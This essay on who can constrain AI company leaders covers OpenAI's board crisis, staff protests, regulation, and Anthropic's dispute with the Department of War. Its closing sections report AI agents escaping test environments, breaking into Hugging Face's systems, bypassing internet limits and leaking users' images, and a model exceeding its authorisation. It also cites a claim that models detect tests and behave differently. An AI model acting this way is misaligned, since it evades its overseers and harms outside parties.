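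At the trial in May 2026, Toner described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati said that Altman had told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury found for OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The claims before the jury concerned promises about OpenAI's non-profit status, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

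The testimony suggests that staff signed the letter not only to support Altman but also because they feared what would happen without him. Murati signed even though she had supplied much of the evidence against him. Sutskever told the court that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his own shares that weekend. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. These are recollections from years later, and people may prefer to remember that they acted on principle.

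### An alliance more than a balance

Altman prevailed because staff and investors both sided with him against the board, not because they wanted different things and blocked each other. Regulators played no visible part. The directors could legally dismiss him, but they had no support from any group that could keep the company running.

Staff and investors also gave each other more leverage. Without Microsoft's offer, hundreds of employees would have had to find new jobs separately, and some would have hesitated. Microsoft needed the staff too, because gaining only two executives would have left it with a large investment in a weakened company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had worried about employees leaving in large numbers and had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining a rival, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls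 OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board but influenced who joined it. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two. One of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella called Microsoft's input "suggestions". South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that other investors were working for Altman's return at the same time.

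The board could have let OpenAI collapse rather than reinstate Altman, but it would then have lost its influence over what the company's researchers did next. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. A mass resignation threat has little force against directors who would accept the company's end. But closing OpenAI would not have ended the work, because most of its staff had a standing offer to continue it at Microsoft. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed.

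The directors won some concessions by refusing to resign immediately. Altman lost his board seat for almost four months and had to submit to an investigation, and D'Angelo stayed on the board. The staff had demanded that all the directors resign and had proposed two new ones, but one of them, the former congressman Will Hurd, did not join. Altman had the support of 97% of the staff and the largest investor, but he still had to negotiate with the directors because they could legally refuse.

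*Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (2005), by the economists Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin, describes a similar alliance between workers and a manager who enjoys running a company but owns little of it. An outside bidder could buy the company and replace him. He can defend himself by giving workers generous long-term contracts, which the bidder would have to honour, making the company less attractive to buy. The workers want to keep a manager who pays them well, so they lobby against the takeover or refuse to sell their own shares to the bidder.

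The other shareholders bear most of the cost, as they do with the private spending that Jensen and Meckling described. Pagano and Volpin therefore predict that wages will be higher where managers own less of the company, and lower after a takeover.

Pagano and Volpin's model explains part of what happened at OpenAI. Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that he owned no equity in the company, and his employees' valuable shares played the role that generous wages play in the model. But the model's workers help a manager resist people who want a higher return on their money. At OpenAI, the threat came from directors who had no financial stake and were protecting the company's mission, and the employees and the largest investor both sided with Altman. A leader who expects trouble from such directors can prepare by paying staff in shares, because shares give employees and investors a common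 interest in the company's growth.

### When staff want something their leaders do not

In 2023 OpenAI's staff had an ousted chief executive to support, an investor's offer to employ them all, and shares whose value his return was likely to protect. Employees who want to slow their leaders down usually have none of these advantages. The chief executive will not organise the protest, rivals may be moving just as fast, and a delay may lower the value of everyone's shares.

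Google's staff have nevertheless changed their leaders' minds. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The leaders had accepted the work and would probably have continued it without the protests. But the contract was small for Google. It was reportedly worth about $9 million initially, although some executives hoped for much more.

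Google reversed the concession in February 2025, when it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. It had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024, after employees held sit-ins asking it to give up a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. The deal, which Google shared with Amazon, was reportedly worth $1.2 billion.

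In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, some of them from DeepMind, called on chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a deal that would let the American military use Gemini in classified operations, as Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories included directors and vice-presidents. Google had already proposed contract terms to prevent Gemini's use in domestic mass surveillance and restrict its use in autonomous weapons. Its leaders therefore shared some of the signatories' concerns but were willing to negotiate, while the signatories wanted no such deal. The signatories made up about a third of 1% of the more than 180,000 people employed by Google's parent company, compared with 97% at OpenAI in 2023. Pichai could lose all 600 and still run the company, unless they included people DeepMind could not replace.

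OpenAI's safety researchers had scarcer skills, but their departures still did not persuade its leaders to change course. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to devote much more of its effort to safety. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, shortly after he and Sutskever left.

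Later in 2024, OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, which studied whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI offered the team's members other jobs, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. She said about half of her team did the same. The departures fit Hirschman's warning that an organisation can lose its critics when people leave. Leike and several colleagues joined Anthropic, which may have changed the balance between the two companies but did not change OpenAI's course.

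An employee who resigns alone can mainly inform people outside the company. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. Giving up the shares made his warning harder to dismiss as insincere. But Anthropic's leaders were already saying publicly that AI carried catastrophic risks, and losing one researcher does not force a company to change its plans. Anthropic paused general releases almost three months later, but crediting Coxon with that decision would require evidence that his departure had influenced the people who made it.

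### The letter that leaders also signed

In July 2026 staff from several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with far more signatures than most earlier protests. One copy lists 1,171 signatures, and the number had risen to 1,224 a day after publication, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace that work.

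The signatories asked the government, rather than the companies, to make it possible to slow down later. They did not ask for a slowdown now, and nobody threatened to resign or refuse work. They argued that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause.

Many of the companies' leaders signed the statement, including Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

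*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said in a podcast interview the same day that companies might have to slow down so that society could adapt. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore asking for something their leaders already favoured, at least in public. In Nordlinger's terms this was agreement, so it does not show whether staff could have overruled their leaders. Meta and Google would make better tests, but individual executives at both had signed.

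The signatories disagreed about what they had endorsed. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped the rules would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Mowshowitz admired the wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how serious the danger was or when to act. That breadth helps explain the number of signatures, but it also means that many signatories might oppose any particular slowdown.

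The statement's effects are hard to separate from those of other events. A week before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its test models had escaped from their testing environment and broken into another company's systems, which gave leaders and officials a separate reason to consider slowing down. The White House accord and Anthropic's pause followed in the autumn. Both fit the signatories' concerns, but neither was the international effort they had asked for.

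Staff may also influence leaders before any open disagreement. A company that recruits people by promising to take safety seriously has to behave in ways that keep them, and its leaders may drop a plan because they expect researchers to object. In that case, there would be no petition or resignation for outsiders to see. This kind of influence may partly explain the endorsements of July 2026, or the leaders may have reached the same view themselves. Private discussions from before the statement would help to show which, especially any in which leaders changed a plan after hearing from staff.

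### Shares and silence

Employees' shares can be worth millions or billions of dollars. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Achiam acknowledged in court that his OpenAI stake was worth more than $10 million. Sutskever's was worth about $7 billion and Brockman's about $30 billion. If a safety delay lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million.

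That loss does not keep everyone quiet, since Achiam signed the July statement. But the signatories wanted a way to control the pace of all the leading companies at once, which would hurt an employee's shares less than a delay at his company alone. Wealth can also make people more independent, because someone who has already sold $10 million in shares can afford to resign.

Employees of a private company usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale before they can sell their shares, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. After a listing, they can sell vested shares on the stock exchange once any initial restrictions end. Anthropic's listing may therefore make it easier for long-serving staff to leave, although they still lose their class E votes if they leave for a competitor.

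OpenAI once used shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and to keep the agreement secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that the company had already begun changing its exit documents. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

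Former staff had asked to keep their shares without giving up the right to criticise OpenAI, and they largely got it. If Altman's account is right, he wanted the change before the story appeared, but publicity at least sped it up. The terms were also hard to defend to new recruits, and removing them did not delay any product. The episode shows that staff can win when exposure embarrasses leaders and the remedy hardly disrupts the business. It is weaker evidence on whether they could win a long delay to a new model.

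In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after those routes failed.

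OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline that March as part of the changes following Altman's return. Employees can use an internal hotline to tell directors about a problem that executives would prefer to hide, but it doesn't help them if the directors already know and have decided to do nothing.

California has since met part of the demand. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an event in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company who has the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal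 channel and keep anyone who uses it informed of progress.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger during other work may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It does not give staff a right to take their concerns to the press. It also does not let them halt the company's work, so a researcher who reports a dangerous model cannot prevent its release while officials investigate.

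A protected disclosure can still give an attorney general information that leaders would otherwise control, and it is much less risky for the employee than resigning publicly. Whether the leaders then have to change course depends on what the attorney general can do with that information.

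## What regulators can and cannot make leaders do

California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the state's frontier AI law, but that law gives him no power to keep a dangerous model off the market, even if an employee warns him about it. Other public bodies can do more. Between them, governments can require a developer to disclose information, block its products, fine it, set conditions on changes to its structure, and pressure it through contracts and emergency law.

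### Duties to disclose

California's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a safety report with each new model. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The companies still decide how much risk is acceptable.

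New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

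| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Start | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, frontier AI | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Safety plan, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, with similar thresholds | Safety plan, reports on new models, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
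| Illinois, biometric data | Private companies that collect face scans, fingerprints and similar data | Written consent from each person | 2008 | $5,000 per person, payable to that person |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and, for the most capable models, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

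The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic brings in $1 million of revenue roughly every eight minutes, and three per cent of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

Disclosure can still constrain leaders, because outsiders can compare a company's published plan with what it does. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its own plan required for models with dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it had complied. Because OpenAI had written the plan, it was well placed to argue about its meaning.

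Only the attorney general could have taken that complaint to court. Illinois's biometric privacy law, by contrast, lets people sue a company that has misused their data. Facebook users sued over software that recognised faces in their photos, and the company agreed to pay $650 million. It shut the system down in 2021. Such private lawsuits don't depend on one official's willingness to act, but they work best when many people can show the same violation, which is harder with a risk of catastrophe.

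### Stopping and fining

The European Union has stronger powers over a model itself. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and test the models. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, for those models, with the duties these powers enforce.

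Before it could enforce these duties, the Commission relied on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The enforcement powers are still largely untried, and the Commission tends to work slowly, while a developer may release several generations of models in two years. The Commission took that long to fine X, Musk's social network, €120 million in a case it opened under a different law in December 2023.

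At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country. OpenAI restored service four weeks later, after it explained how it used people's data, made it easier for them to object to that use, and added an age check. The authority made OpenAI change its product, but not the model or its release in other countries.

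Leaders can also keep a product out of a regulator's market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in the EU, because it considered European rules unpredictable. A company that does this gives up European sales but can carry on as planned elsewhere.

### Approving a company's structure

Because OpenAI began as a charity, two state attorneys general had power over it that they do not have over Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX. In the United States, these officials supervise charities and can go to court if a charity diverts its assets from its stated purpose. OpenAI's non-profit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could both challenge OpenAI's plan to reorganise.

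The attorneys general didn't need a new law or proof that OpenAI's models were dangerous. A lawsuit could have delayed the reorganisation past SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025, so the terms of SoftBank's investment also made it expensive for OpenAI to resist the attorneys general.

OpenAI accepted conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The conditions preserved the foundation's power over the board and its safety committee's power to halt a release. They also required the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. OpenAI also agreed to stay in California and to tell the attorneys general about major changes to its governance.

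The attorneys general's conditions changed who may overrule OpenAI's leaders, which a fine would not have done. But they let the foundation and the company keep overlapping boards, which weakens this check. The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments, but they have less leverage now that they are no longer holding up a transaction its leaders urgently want. They would regain some of it if OpenAI needed their consent to change the agreement before listing its shares.

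### Anthropic refuses the Department of War

Governments can also use their position as customers to pressure a company. The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Lawsuits have made many of the emails and memos public, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

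American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the Department of Defense looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

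On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might force it to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

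Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. His formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, called Anthropic's conduct hostile and warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

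### Two courts, two answers

Lawfare noted that no domestic company was known to have been designated a supply-chain risk before. Hegseth had used two statutes that define such a risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
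| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| View of the government's motive | It was punishing Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

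In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. In August she found that the measures violated Anthropic's right to free speech and its right to a hearing before being punished. By then the government had backed away from the memo's main technical claim, and it did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department was running it.

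The appeals court was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, giving more weight to the department's need to secure AI during an active military conflict than to Anthropic's potential losses, which it described as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

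The judges disagreed about motive. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson said at the May hearing that she did "not see any evidence of maliciousness". Two of the three judges decided that the law did not require maliciousness. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they read "manipulate" in the statute to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the reason.

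Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when the Pentagon expected it to, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused some government requests, including in a 2025 case involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

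As the majority recognized, a developer can shape what a model will do before handing it over, even if it has no access afterwards. But the department and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before using it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why such tests would miss a hidden restriction. Henderson warned more broadly in her dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

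One valid designation is enough to keep Anthropic out of defence work. The California court has barred the government's wider measures, including the ban on all commercial dealings with military contractors, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to keep treating the surviving designation as binding. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

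### What the refusal cost

The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's later annualized revenue. The possible loss of other customers mattered far more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about the government's measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

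Anthropic told the court that the measures, if fully enforced, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By October it was saying that the blacklisting had already cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. In March, however, Amodei (2026) had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. These accounts are partly compatible, because Hegseth's announcement was much broader than the formal letter that followed. But all the estimates come from Anthropic, which had a reason to stress the damage in court and play it down to customers.

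Anthropic withstood the loss and raised more than $107 billion in November. A smaller developer, or one that depended on defence work, might have had to give in.

The refusal is a clear case of defiance. Anthropic's leaders held their position after a powerful part of the government had punished them, and no public evidence suggests that investors ordered them to. Staff opinion may have made the decision easier. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and some of Anthropic's own researchers might have left if Amodei had given in.

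The leaders also benefited because public bodies disagreed with one another. A court protected them from the department's broadest measures, and other agencies still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Amodei on Mythos, the company's new model for finding software weaknesses, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it. If the White House, Congress, the courts and the agencies had all sided with Hegseth, Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse.

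Anthropic's refusal to accept the "all lawful use" standard had little effect on what the military could do with AI in general. Axios reports that other developers accepted the standard. Amodei could decide what his company would supply, but he could not stop the military from getting similar technology elsewhere.

### Why regulators often hold back

Regulators can rarely judge a frontier model without help from the company that built it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and argues that all oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate the system independently. American medical regulators can usually do this because most of the roughly 1,250 AI-based medical devices they had authorised by early 2025 do one narrow task, and reviewers can check how well each performs.

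Rost hypothesizes that frontier models are harder to check because some can detect a test and behave differently during it, so a regulator could have every document and still not know how a model would behave in use. He rated all six cases himself, and he acknowledges that oversight of the most capable systems may be weak because companies designed their commitments to be voluntary, not because the systems are capable.

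A second reason for restraint is that governments depend on the companies' products. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the armed forces had used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and that it was so deeply embedded in military systems that an analyst called removing it "painful". This explains why the government wanted up to six more months of service from Anthropic when it had just designated the company a supply chain risk. But dependence can also make a government more demanding, because an official who relies on a model for military operations has a strong reason to insist that its developer cannot restrict its use.

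Governments also compete with one another for companies, jobs and technological leadership. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the reorganisation. The company said it had no plans to move, but Bonta was concerned enough to make staying in the state part of the agreement. National governments similarly worry about falling behind China. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so states that pass such laws may also have to defend them against the federal government.

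Companies can also influence the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain the regulation they want, because each firm has much more at stake in a rule than each member of the public does. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Lobbying may have helped AI companies defeat California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and let the attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The law he signed a year later relies mainly on disclosure. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it targeted large models regardless of how people used them, so the veto alone does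 not prove that he was serving the industry.

Political spending has grown since then. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, raised more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours regulation.

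This division makes the industry less likely to capture its regulators completely, but it doesn't leave the public in charge. CNA notes that Amodei has called for rules covering every American frontier developer. Such rules would also stop rivals from gaining an advantage when Anthropic is cautious. Leaders on both sides are using their wealth to seek the regulation they prefer.

### Could the state take control?

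A government that cannot persuade or regulate a developer might take it over. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that outright seizure is the extreme case. Officials can first demand information about models, then require their permission for some releases, and later bring developers into classified military work. The company would stay private, but its leaders would lose much of their control over who could use its models and when.

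A US executive order issued in mid-2026 rejected compulsory licensing but created a voluntary process through which developers can give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. Several AI executives reportedly believed they were expected to give this access. Trump has also shown interest in the government taking stakes in the leading developers, as it has in the chipmaker Intel. As a shareholder, the government would have a financial reason to favour growth over caution.

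The Cairo Review expects hard nationalisation only after a crisis, such as an alarming jump in a model's abilities or a major Chinese breakthrough. A president might also need Congress's support. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so on his own. Congress could change the law, however, and would be more likely to do so in an emergency.

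In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, assumes that the government would find a legal way to nationalize a lab and asks what it would get. In an invented scenario, officials force Anthropic to hand over a model, but competitors overtake it within a few months. Officials then demand a version that does not refuse requests. Staff take twice as long as usual to produce it, and three or four crucial researchers leave. Investors become nervous, the company struggles to pay for its computing contracts, and the government has to rescue it, ending up in control of a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

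The scenario is plausible because researchers are scarce and mobile. The essay notes that Meta hired leading researchers on enormous pay packages and still had not caught up by early 2026. China also offers some support for the argument. The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing, which faces fewer legal obstacles to a takeover, prefers to steer its AI companies because seizing them could drive away the engineers it needs.

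But Meta's difficulties show only that money may not be enough to build a good team, not that coercion would destroy one. Patriotism would keep some researchers in their jobs, especially in a war. Others might have nowhere to go if the government controlled the supply of chips and imposed the same terms on every American developer. Officials might also be satisfied with a year-old model, since many military uses require reliability more than the latest abilities.

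The threat that staff will leave protects leaders mainly when the government wants them to build something, because delaying a release requires much less cooperation from staff. In June 2026 American officials temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because they believed that someone had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, it remained unclear who had the authority to make that decision.

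## How rivals and automated research change the balance

Competition can push leaders to move faster even when nobody can overrule them. But as AI systems take over more of a developer's research, its leaders depend less on the people who used to do it.

### Are leaders bound by their rivals?

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to only one, admitting outside evaluators. The second, common limits on the speed of progress, requires other companies to agree, and some forms of agreement may be illegal without government support. The third requires cooperation between governments, including China's. On this account, even a leader who fully controls his company cannot set the pace of progress alone.

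Rivals limit a company's leaders by giving its investors, staff and customers somewhere else to go, though they cannot dismiss or fine those leaders. *What if Anthropic is right* makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that capital, engineers and customers would leave a company that stopped alone, so a one-sided pause amounts to surrender. How much this threatens leaders depends on how easily those groups can leave and whether they want to. Anthropic's shareholders cannot take back the money they paid in November, and some of the researchers who asked for a way to slow down might prefer an employer that slowed down.

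Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two developers rates an outcome 4 if it races while the other slows down, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. Racing is better for each developer whatever the other does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. Both therefore race and get 2, although they could have had 3 if both had slowed down.

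The scores depend on what leaders want. A leader who fears an accident may score racing alone at only 2.5. She would then prefer to slow down if she could be sure the other company was doing the same. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A leader who fears an accident would keep such a promise willingly, while one with the earlier scores would keep it only if she expected rivals to notice a breach and respond.

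Leaders' public statements do not show which scores they have, because both kinds of leader would like everyone else to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's essay, while Trump rejected a slowdown. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies need not wait for legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Musk's support was more limited. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

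In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. Karpf accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei, or the industry as a whole, decide how to restrain it.

A pause by one company might achieve something even if its rivals carried on. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that the opposite view ignores how other people would react. After Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute. A leading developer that stopped work might alarm governments even more, and they could then impose limits on its rivals. This is speculative, because no leading developer has tried it.

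### What the companies held back in 2026

However, several developers have delayed training or a release. OpenAI's first pause followed the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI described the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026).

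On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Users' images leaked as a result, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the company's second training pause to this incident. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

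That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

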